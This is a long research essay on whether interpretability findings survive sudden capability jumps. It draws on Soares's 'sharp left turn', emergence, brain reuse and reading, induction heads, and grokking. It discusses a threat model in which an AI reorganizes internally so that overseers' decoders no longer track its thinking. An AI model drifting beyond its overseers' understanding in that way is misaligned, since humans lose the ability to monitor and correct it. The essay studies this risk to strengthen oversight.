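All of this takes access and effort, so people may infer internal change from a graph of performance instead. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, which means it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Sudden jumps of this kind look like what Soares describes.

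Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, and the digits are roughly independent, it gets an answer of $L$ digits entirely right with probability

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

Suppose the probability $p$ of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 over three model sizes. Accuracy on five-digit answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks like more of a breakthrough than the fall in the expected number of wrong digits from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic. Larger test sets also showed that small models that had seemed unable to do the tasks did better than chance. In a large collection of benchmark tasks, more than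 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

Later work found jumps that persist when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots results on two multiple-choice exams against pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text. Performance starts to improve once the loss falls below a certain point, even when the score is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models learning addition from different random starting points form separate clusters that succeed or fail on longer sums, and the clusters remain under a continuous score.

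The claim that emergence is only a scoring artefact therefore looks wrong, though the artefact is real and probably accounts for many of the early examples. The dispute is mostly about outputs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) goes further and infers a reorganization from simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Agreement between measures makes a scoring artefact unlikely. But a model's choice of words can change abruptly because it learned one new skill, started to use an old one more, or replaced its algorithm, and these measures can't distinguish the three.

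A smooth curve is no better as evidence of continuity. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that models learn many separate skills, each of which they either have or lack, starting with the ones that are useful most often. If the frequency of the $k$-th skill is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then a model with the first $n$ skills has a loss of

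$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain after learning every skill. With $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the number of skills removes about 24% of the avoidable loss. Each new skill matters so little to the average that the curve looks smooth.

To show that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed such a law. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Performance on each subtask stayed flat and then improved quickly, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss declined smoothly. In the Pythia family of language models, predictions of some tokens improved greatly from one model size to the next, but for most tokens the improvement was spread over several sizes. The theory can explain this gradual improvement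 by assuming that most predictions draw on several skills, though Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory also usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

If the theory is right, earlier findings should carry over, because a larger model keeps its predecessor's skills and adds rarer ones. Those findings would remain true but cover a shrinking share of what the model can do. The loss curve can't confirm this. Michaud and colleagues say that scaling might instead completely change what networks learn, and that only studies of the internals can settle the matter. A sudden improvement on a single task doesn't settle it either. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that such an improvement could reflect one reusable computation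 or several partial ones.

### When is an earlier finding void?

An earlier finding is obsolete if it can't be used to predict or control the later model, either as it stands or after being translated to that model with little effort. To remain useful, a probe has to do better than guessing on new prompts, and a steering vector has to work better than a random direction of the same size. A circuit diagram has to predict what happens when someone removes the parts that play the same roles in the new model.

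The translation has to take much less work than making the discovery again. With enough labelled examples, anyone can "translate" an old probe by training a new one, but that wouldn't show whether the old one still had value. Fitting a linear map on ordinary prompts is a fair example of a translation that takes little work. In the toy model, the falsehood probe passes after translation, even once lies and mistakes have separate representations, but the original finding was never about lies. A direction that can still be used to detect a concept, but no longer to steer behaviour, has lost only part of its value.

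This test shows whether a finding carries over, so a void finding does not yet prove reorganization. The finding may have been incomplete from the start. A researcher can check this by repeating the original experiment on the old model with a wider range of prompts. If the finding holds up there but fails on the new model, she still has to identify the algorithm or concept that replaced the old one, because a change of geometry too complicated for a simple map to capture would produce the same failure.

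## Did human intelligence come from a rebuilt brain?

Soares's one real precedent for a sharp left turn is the step from apes to humans. In his story, the brain scanners fall behind when the primates' descendants start to think in a new way. Neuroscientists can't directly test the natural assumption that this took a new kind of brain, because they can't scan extinct apes. Instead, they compare living species and study people learning skills, such as reading, that are too recent for the brain to have evolved for them.

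### Old circuits with new jobs

In *Neural reuse* (2010), Michael Anderson argued that existing brain circuits commonly take on new uses, during evolution and within a single life, and often keep their old ones. For example, neuroscientists long associated Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, with language, but it is also active when people prepare a movement, recognise someone else's action or listen to music. Activity alone doesn't show that a region contributes to a task, but Anderson also cites a causal test. When researchers electrically stimulated a site in the left angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, patients lost both the ability to calculate and the awareness of their own fingers.

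To find out how common this is, Anderson pooled 1,469 brain-imaging experiments from 11 domains, including vision, language, mathematics and emotion. Each result was the difference in brain activity between a task and a control task, so a region that only helps people see the words shouldn't show up in a language experiment. He divided the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into about 1,000 small regions. Of the 968 that were active in at least one experiment, 91.8% were active in two or more domains, and the average region was active in 4.32. When he used 66 larger regions instead, the average rose to 9.09 of the 11 domains.

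These counts probably make reuse look more precise than it is. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so even a small region in this analysis contains about 16 million, and two tasks could activate the same region through different cells. The average region also had only about 11 reported activations, and a single stray one in a second domain was enough for the region to count as reused. The counts are good evidence that brain regions don't each serve a single faculty, but much weaker evidence that the same circuit does the same computation in every task.

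Anderson's theory also predicts that more recent abilities should depend on regions scattered across the brain, because new abilities draw on whatever useful circuits already exist, and those are unlikely to be neighbours. Of the domains he tested, language was the most scattered and attention the least. Older regions should also have more uses, because they have been available for longer. Anderson found the expected correlation, but it explained only 10% to 17% of the variation, and he had to assume that regions further back in the brain are older, which he calls an oversimplification.

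A commentary, *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), objected that chemistry, genetics and linguistics are full of reuse too, and that the brain's examples may have arisen coincidentally from separate causes, with no general principle behind them. If there is no such principle, the human case gives little reason to expect that a more capable AI will also build on its old circuits.

### What learning to read does to a brain

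Reading is only a few thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have built a brain region for it. Yet Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)* describes a region on the underside of the left hemisphere, the visual word form area, that responds to words in all good readers, whatever their script. A patient with epilepsy lost the ability to read when surgeons removed this region. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explain its consistent location with their neuronal recycling hypothesis, which holds that a cultural invention takes over older circuits that already perform a similar function.

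Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults to see what those circuits do in someone who can't read (*How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*). Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults and 31 had gone to school as children. The site responded to pictures of faces and tools, so it seems to have a general role in analysing shapes. It responded more strongly to strings of letters in better readers, and reading skill accounted for 46.5% of the variation between people. The effect also appeared among people who had never gone to school, which suggests that learning to read as an adult is enough to produce it.

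The area's earlier uses mostly survived. The illiterate group responded more strongly to faces at the word site than 11 readers of similar social background did, which is expected if words and faces compete for space. But reading skill made no difference at the spot where each person responded most to faces, and readers showed weaker responses only farther from it. The researchers call the competition modest, though they compared different people rather than scanning the same people before and after they learned to read.

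Much of what people gained from learning to read came from a new way to activate existing brain regions. Dehaene and colleagues gave everyone simple instructions to do a calculation or press a button. Spoken instructions activated the regions for calculation and hand movement equally in all the groups. Written instructions didn't activate those regions in the illiterate group, but in good readers they did so as strongly as speech.

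If a neuroscientist had mapped these regions only in illiterate people, most of her findings would also hold for readers, but her map would not include reading. The face region would be where she had placed it, though its borders would be different. She would have correctly described the word region as one that handles shapes, but she would not know that in readers some of those shapes stand for spoken words.

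Other evidence suggests that a region's connections matter more than its original visual function. Hannagan, Amedi and colleagues (2015), in *Origins of the specialization for letters and numbers in ventral occipitotemporal cortex*, point out that the areas for letters and numbers are in the same places in blind and sighted people, so visual experience can't determine their locations. They suggest that the locations may depend on how the region is wired to the rest of the brain. If so, knowing what a circuit connects to could help researchers predict its next use.

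### Scaled up, or rewired?

The reading study shows how a human brain absorbs a new skill, but all the adults in it already had language and abstract thought. For the step from apes to humans, the best evidence that little changed comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension and counts the cell nuclei in samples. Her counts give humans about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected in a primate brain of that size. Primates pack in neurons efficiently as their brains grow, whereas rodents' neurons get larger as they become more numerous. By her estimate, a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of more than 30 kilograms.

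A neuron count doesn't show how the neurons are connected, though, and two networks with the same number of units can run very different algorithms. In *Darwin's mistake*, from 2008, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that Darwin was wrong to see only a difference of degree between human and animal minds. An animal that is shown the pair AA and picks BB over CD as its match may be reasoning about sameness, or it may only be noticing that both pairs look uniform. People can also see that a captain is to a ship as a mayor is to a city, an analogy that doesn't depend on what any of the four look like. Penn and colleagues thought that only humans reason about the roles things play in a relation, and that this ability underlies human thinking about hidden causes and other minds.

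If they are right, the human mind runs a new algorithm, which is the kind of reorganization that matters for interpretability. But their evidence is mostly about behaviour, and an animal might fail a test either because it lacks the algorithm or because it runs a similar one too unreliably to pass. Capability curves for language models are ambiguous in the same way.

Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen proposed in 2013 that scaling alone could have rewired the cortex. In the human lineage, the association cortex, which lies between the areas for sensing and movement, expanded far more than those areas did. Their tethering hypothesis is that chemical signals during development, together with input from the senses, fix the wiring of the sensory areas. They suggest that as the cortex grew, much of the association cortex ended up beyond the reach of these influences and formed its own long-range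 networks, including some that people use to remember and imagine. Herculano-Houzel's counts would look the same with or without this rewiring.

The language pathways show a similar mixture of old and new. The arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres between the temporal and frontal lobes, reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in other primates. When James Rilling and colleagues compared brain scans in 2008, its branch to the middle temporal gyrus looked almost uniquely human. In 2025, however, Yannick Becker and colleagues reported a weaker version of that branch in both wild and captive chimpanzees, so evolution seems to have strengthened an existing connection. This is evidence against a new pathway, but weaker evidence against a new algorithm, because strengthening a connection can change what a network computes.

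### What a map of the parts leaves out

The evidence for reuse and the evidence for reorganization are compatible because they mostly concern different things. Anderson distinguishes a circuit's "working", the low-level operation it performs, from its uses, the tasks that draw on that operation. He thinks workings are fairly fixed, because if any patch of cortex could learn to do anything, new abilities would fit into compact areas that need fewer long connections, and he found that language doesn't fit this pattern. He also found that domains sharing many regions still differed in which regions tended to be active together.

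Suppose four brain regions, A, B, C and D, are all active in two tasks. In one task, A exchanges information with B, and C with D. In the other, A exchanges information with C, and B with D. A scientist who records only which regions are active will get the same result for both tasks. Even if she knows what each region does to its inputs, she can't tell what the whole system is computing until she knows where those inputs come from. A researcher who had identified every attention head in a language model, but not how the heads pass information to one another, would have the same problem.

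So Soares's thought experiment is at least partly plausible anatomically. If a topologist pictured a doughnut while thinking about surfaces with a hole, the scientists' old decoder for the visual cortex might recover something like the doughnut, but it wouldn't recover her proof, because the mental image doesn't contain her argument.

An old decoder might also read a circuit correctly but miss what the circuit is now used for. Anderson describes experiments in which people who have just seen a small number are quicker to spot a target on their left, while a large number makes them quicker on the right. One proposed explanation is that the brain represents numbers along a mental line and moves along it using a circuit that originally shifted attention in space. If a scientist had learned to read that circuit in monkeys, her decoder would indicate that a person looking at the digit 2 was attending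 to the left. That would be accurate, but she wouldn't know the person was thinking about a number. A researcher watching a model's copying circuit could similarly miss that the model had started using it for passwords.

Reuse also gives the scientists more to work with than the thought experiment suggests. If a circuit keeps working the same way, knowing how it works in apes helps them narrow down what it can contribute in humans. Anderson discusses speech as a possible example. Stimulating part of a monkey's motor cortex moves its mouth and tongue towards a particular posture, whatever position they start from. People also produce each basic speech sound by moving towards a posture. A scientist who understood the monkey's circuit couldn't have predicted language, but she would have had a good idea of what to look for when studying how people make speech sounds.

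### Was the jump in the brain at all?

A different objection to the precedent is that the sudden part of human history happened outside the brain. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, starts from the fact that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. For most species, only genes carry information to the next generation. Humans also pass on part of what they have learned, through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, and that only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them:

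$$1.2 \times 10^9 \times 10^{-4} \approx 10^5$$

Culture would then accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The calculation assumes that one update in a brain equals one generation of selection, which is little more than a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were off by a factor of a thousand. Pope concludes that brains improved smoothly and that the jump came when culture removed a bottleneck. He sees no similar bottleneck in AI, because developers already put most of their computing into training one large model and don't delete what it has learned after every step.

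Pope's account is only partly good news for interpretability. It removes most of the reason to think that a jump in capability requires a large change in the brain's design. But culture also changes what each brain learns, as the study of reading shows. Topology is a product of culture, so scientists who had perfectly decoded a person from 50,000 years ago still couldn't follow a modern topologist's thoughts, even if the two people had been born with the same kind of brain.

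Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, replied that the human case must be some evidence. If civilization had instead taken millions of years of steady progress, and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would have found a sharp left turn in AI less likely. In the comments, Pope restated the dispute as one about probabilities. Let $G$ be the claim that general features of optimization cause sharp left turns, and let $J$ be the human jump. By Bayes' rule,

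$$\frac{P(G \mid J)}{P(\text{not } G \mid J)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(J \mid G)}{P(J \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Pope reads Soares as thinking that the jump would have been very unlikely without such general features, which makes the last fraction very large. Pope thinks culture would have produced the jump anyway, so the fraction is about 1 and the jump is no evidence for $G$. If culture alone had a 50% chance of producing the jump, the fraction would be 2, which would raise a 20% belief in $G$ to 33%. Mowshowitz didn't think the jump was as predictable as Pope does, but he conceded that if it was, people should argue about the mechanisms and stop citing the outcome.

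Pope's critics also doubt that passing on knowledge explains enough. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues that progress needs people to produce ideas, share them, select the good ones, and keep building on them, and that Pope deals only with the sharing. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense. Byrnes thinks an AI that could learn autonomously in this way might go arbitrarily far beyond what humans know, and that the ability to transmit knowledge wouldn't be enough to get it there.

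One commenter on Pope's post accepted his account of human history but suspected that learners absorb whatever is nearby until they understand enough to choose what to learn next, after which each insight makes others easier to reach. An AI that crossed this threshold after reading much of the internet might suddenly get far more out of what it had read. Another commenter doubted this because plenty of moderately intelligent people understand scientific reasoning and try to use it without leaping ahead of everyone else.

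Such a threshold wouldn't require a rebuilt brain. Suppose each generation keeps 90% of the knowledge it inherits and adds one new unit. Knowledge levels off at 10 units, because each generation then loses as much as it adds. If people become slightly better at telling good ideas from bad ones and keep 99%, the limit rises to 100 units, and if they lose nothing, there is no limit. Scientists scanning people's brains as they crossed the threshold might see hardly any change. They would discover the problem only generations later, when people were thinking about subjects that no earlier brain had contained.

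## What did the abrupt appearance of induction heads change inside the model?

Researchers can save copies of a neural network, called checkpoints, as it trains. Examining these checkpoints lets them study a sudden gain in ability from before it starts until after it ends. The best-documented example in language models is the appearance of induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence.

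### A phase change early in training

If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the first head in the two-head circuit described earlier marks "Dursley" as "preceded by Mrs". The next time the model reads "Mrs", the induction head, in a later layer, finds this mark and makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. They wanted to know how much the models benefited from a longer context, so they compared the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text:

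$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

In every model with at least two layers, the score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The rise happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for large models is the first 1% to 2% of training.

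Induction heads formed during the same part of training as the jump in capability, when the otherwise smooth loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which have no later layer to read what the first layer writes, showed neither the bump nor the jump. The timing didn't match any scheduled change in the training settings.

Olsson and colleagues also compared the models' predictions before and after this phase change on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. But they became worse at predicting "Potter" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A circuit that copies earlier sequences would produce both results.

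### Did the heads cause the jump?

Something else in the models could have changed in the same window, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. In the first layer, the key at "Dursley" normally describes only "Dursley", so a head there can't search for the word that followed "Mrs". The researchers mixed each key with the one before it:

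$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, which $\sigma$ turns into a proportion between 0 and 1. With these "smeared keys", the key at "Dursley" also contains information about "Mrs", so one head can do what normally takes two. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning they had lacked, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the ability to form the circuit controls when the jump happens, at least in models this small.

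The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads from models with up to six layers. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning, as they measured it. Removing induction heads from small models with MLPs also reduced in-context learning, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that these heads were the main mechanism.

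Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from their full-scale models, which had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. For those models, they mainly showed that the heads and the score rose together, using only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model. Larger models have room for more kinds of circuit, and the researchers thought some of these might form in the same window and contribute more than induction heads do.

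### Gradual causes of an abrupt change

Later research suggests that the process behind the jump was fairly gradual. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied a toy transformer with two attention layers. The model read a list of items, each followed by a label, and then had to give the label of one of them. With items that are vectors of 64 numbers, it has 114,688 weights. Under simplifying assumptions, including that all weights start at zero, the researchers proved that training can move the weights along only 19 directions, however large the model is.

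Only three of the 19 parameters describing these directions grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final query attend to the label with the matching item, and the third outputs that label. Together they form an induction head. When the researchers trained these three and left out the other 16, the head formed slightly sooner. A large improvement in performance can therefore come from changing a very small part of what training could have altered.

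Smooth growth in three parameters can also produce a sharp change in behaviour, because the circuit needs all of them. As a rough illustration, suppose the circuit's effect is the product of three connection strengths. When all three are at 0.2, the effect is 0.008; at 0.5 it is 0.125, and at 0.9 it is 0.73. The arithmetic resembles the earlier example of five-digit answers, but that jump came from how researchers scored the model, while this one is real because the model can't copy well until every part of the circuit works.

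In larger networks, several heads can contribute to the same jump. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how induction heads form in a controlled setting in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* According to Barez and colleagues, many heads in that study became induction-like gradually, and the sharp transition came from the sum of their contributions.

The training data doesn't seem to contain a sudden trigger either. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training texts contributed most to induction heads in language models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Retraining the models without some of these texts, at most 10% of the data, delayed the heads, and adding extra copies made them form earlier. Removing or copying random texts had no such effect. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and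 strings of gibberish.

The influential texts were spread evenly over the stretch of training that the researchers analysed. Texts from well before or well after the heads appeared still helped when the researchers inserted them into the critical window. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95% of the training texts in that window. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model steadily accumulates what it needs and that the heads appear once it has trained on enough text.

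How soon that happens depends on the training setup. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of weight updates before the heads emerge is approximately

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the number of texts in each update, $C$ is their length in tokens and $T$ is a constant. Doubling the length of the texts makes the heads appear after about 35% fewer updates. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The data also has to reward copying. In artificial text where a repeated token was followed by the same token as before only 10% of the time, the heads never formed.

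A developer could use this formula to estimate when induction heads will appear in a new model, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to prepare for abrupt changes. But researchers could fit the formula only because they already knew which mechanism to look for. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is retrospective. Researchers study a mechanism after it has formed, work out how to measure it, then apply that measure to earlier checkpoints.

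### Learning from examples without copying

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, including tasks beyond literal copying. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found a head that copied random sequences and matched words across English, French and German. This made the broader claim plausible, but it didn't show how much of the model's in-context learning depended on such heads.

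Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the claim by training a one-billion-parameter model with little incentive to copy. They left out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair, which was about 32% of the tokens. The model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences than one trained normally. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random barely affected copying, so the drop in accuracy didn't come from having less data.

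The copy-suppressed model still learned to do other things from examples in its prompt. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", a word it can't copy from the prompt. Across 34 tasks of this general type, the copy-suppressed model averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers prevented this, the copy-suppressed model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Both models acquired these abilities at about the same point in training, though only the normal one went through the phase change.

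The scores are low, and the training didn't eliminate copying completely. A stricter version of the training cut copying by 89%. When the answer never appeared among the examples, the resulting model still beat the normal one on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two clearly differed, but it did worse on most tasks with ordinary prompts. The experiments are fairly strong evidence that some in-context learning can develop without the phase change, but they cover only simple tasks and models of at most 2.8 billion parameters.

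Şahin and colleagues also found that the jump in the score disappeared, even in the normally trained model, when they calculated the score only for tokens that copying couldn't predict. The score seems to measure mostly copying. This weakens a conclusion that Chen and colleagues drew from their retraining experiments, in which delaying induction heads lowered a very similar score and promoting them raised it. They took this as causal evidence that the heads drive in-context learning in general. The result supports a causal link with copying, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can pick up a task from examples.

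Much of that ability seems to depend on function-vector heads. These write a vector into the residual stream that represents the task in the examples, such as naming a country's capital, which leads the model to perform that task on a new input. In a 2025 study described by Şahin and colleagues, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found that function-vector heads have a larger causal effect than induction heads on how well models perform such tasks. Yin and Steinhardt also reported correlational evidence that some heads start as induction heads and later take on other roles in in-context learning. But function-vector heads also developed in the model with suppressed copying, and its performance depended on them, so they can probably develop without a strong set of induction heads.

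The original finding therefore carried over only in part. Induction heads still explain the jump in copying in a model far larger than the ones in which Olsson and colleagues removed heads, but they don't explain in-context learning in general. At least some of this mismatch arose because a score measured something narrower than researchers thought, so the mismatch doesn't show that larger models reorganized.

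### What stayed true after the window?

Models learn which words tend to follow which before they form induction heads. Suppose a researcher had worked out these word-pair statistics from a checkpoint just before the heads formed. Whether her description would still apply afterwards depends on whether the heads replaced the old way of predicting or added to it.

An odd result from Olsson and colleagues suggests that induction heads added copying to the model's ordinary way of predicting tokens. In small models without MLPs, removing most of the heads that weren't induction heads increased the in-context learning score. Their explanation is that the models can predict some tokens either in the ordinary way or by copying. Damaging ordinary prediction leaves more for copying to contribute, which raises the score. If that's right, the models were still using ordinary prediction after induction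 heads appeared.

The researcher's description could then be accurate but much less useful. For example, word-pair statistics might make "Dursley" and "Potter" equally likely after "Mrs" and rule out everything else. If an induction head then multiplies the odds of "Dursley" by seven, the probability of "Potter" falls from 50% to 12.5%, although the statistics haven't changed. Her predictions would go wrong mainly in repetitive text, but such text is common. Copying could predict almost a third of the tokens in the data Şahin and colleagues used.

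Induction heads therefore reorganize the model in the sense that it runs an algorithm it didn't have before. The evidence suggests that this algorithm was added without replacing earlier ones, whereas in grokking a general solution may replace memorized answers. A more direct test would identify the components that produce word-pair predictions before induction heads form, then remove the same components after the heads have formed to see whether the predictions still depend on them.

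Some heads may have been predisposed to become induction heads before training began. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer in a partly trained model, which already contained information about previous tokens, and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model. The strongest induction-like score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The effect is small, but the heads that stood out were also among the top five in the finished model. The model would probably have learned to carry information about previous tokens anyway, because it is useful for other purposes, such as piecing together words that span several tokens, and an induction head can then use it.

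At least one regularity failed after the transition, namely that better language models match human readers more closely. Barez and colleagues describe research comparing models' predictions with how long people take to read each word. The match was closest around the time that induction heads and some other specialised heads appeared, and then it got worse even though the models continued to improve at predicting text. The result concerns the models' outputs and doesn't show which internal change was responsible.

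Slower changes after the window may invalidate more old findings than the abrupt change itself. In the normal model that Şahin and colleagues trained, 12 of 128 heads became strong induction heads early on, but many heads then weakened. Some labels given to heads just after the phase change could therefore no longer fit by the end of training, even without a second jump. If some of these heads take on other roles, as Yin and Steinhardt suggest, a catalogue of heads would need regular updating even while the model seems stable.

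Findings about the new mechanism have carried over better, though not perfectly. Chen and colleagues designed artificial training data based on the texts that had helped a 14-million-parameter model. In a model more than ten times as large, this data raised the induction-head score by about 10%, compared with under 3% for data based on the larger model's own influential texts. The circuit diagram carries over less well. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 sometimes finds the earlier "Mrs", copies its position and attends to the next position. This produces the same copying without the mark "preceded by Mrs", so an intervention on that mark could fail in GPT-2 even though the model still copies.

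The case is relevant to Soares's argument because it shows that a model can abruptly gain a new algorithm and that people can understand it. But the researchers had plenty of time. Elhage and colleagues first worked out how induction heads function by studying small, finished models, and Olsson and colleagues then traced their appearance through training. The skill was also modest, and the models acquired it when they could do little else. Scientists facing a sharp left turn would have to recognise an unfamiliar mechanism in a system that was already highly capable, and they might not have a finished example to learn from.

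## Does grokking show one mechanism replacing another?

Induction heads seem to have added to a model's earlier ways of predicting text without replacing them. Grokking is a likelier case of replacement. In grokking, a small network first fits its training data but does badly on new examples. Then, after much more training on the same data, its accuracy on new examples jumps. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, and *Sharp Left Turn* compares it to a network's possible switch from heuristics to a coherent agent.

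### Addition on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what changes inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

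The finished network adds numbers by adding angles, much as people do when they read a clock. It represents a number $a$ by the sine and cosine of $wa$, where the frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$ sets how far round the circle each step of one goes. It then combines the two numbers using a standard identity,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

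$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each frequency. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the top score at every frequency.

The same method works for smaller numbers. Modulo 7, the sum of 3 and 5 is 1, and the scores with equal weights are:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
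| $k=1$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k=2$ | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Adding a second increases the gap to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, so a network needs several frequencies, and this network used five.

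Nanda and colleagues also tested the explanation causally. When they removed the five frequencies from the network's output, the network did no better than guessing. When they kept only those frequencies, its loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest of the output was mostly noise.

### What happened during the plateau

Once the researchers understood the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms, even before behaviour changes. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the five frequencies in its output, so it falls as the new algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove those five frequencies and keep the rest, so it is low when the network can fit those pairs without the new algorithm.

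Until about epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high. The network was memorizing its training pairs and wasn't using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, a phase Nanda and colleagues call circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. But restricted loss began to fall, and excluded loss rose, which means the network was coming to depend on the five frequencies even for pairs it had already memorized.

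Test loss dropped suddenly only in the third phase, cleanup, which lasted until about epoch 14,000. By then the general algorithm could already solve new pairs if the researchers removed the rest of the output. The remains of the memorized solution had been interfering with it, and test loss fell as training removed them. Restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the new circuit was still improving, but most of it had formed earlier, while the network's behaviour looked stable.

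Excluded loss is also the best evidence that the network replaced its old mechanism instead of adding to it. If the memorized answers had survived, the network could still have got its training pairs right without the five frequencies, but it couldn't. Suppose a researcher had found, at epoch 1,400, which weights stored the answer to 3 + 5. Her finding would have been correct, but by epoch 14,000 it would no longer have helped her predict or control the network. She couldn't have translated it into a finding about the later algorithm either, because that algorithm doesn't store answers to individual pairs. The change of algorithm therefore counts as reorganization. The evidence is weaker, though, because Nanda and colleagues never traced the memorizing circuit and measured it only as whatever still worked without the five frequencies.

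### Why the memorized solution lost

A network that already gets every training example right might seem to have nothing left to learn. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it can still reduce the cost of its solution. Like Nanda and colleagues, they trained networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

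Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ measures errors on the training data, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each extra example, while a general algorithm can keep its weights the same size however many examples there are.

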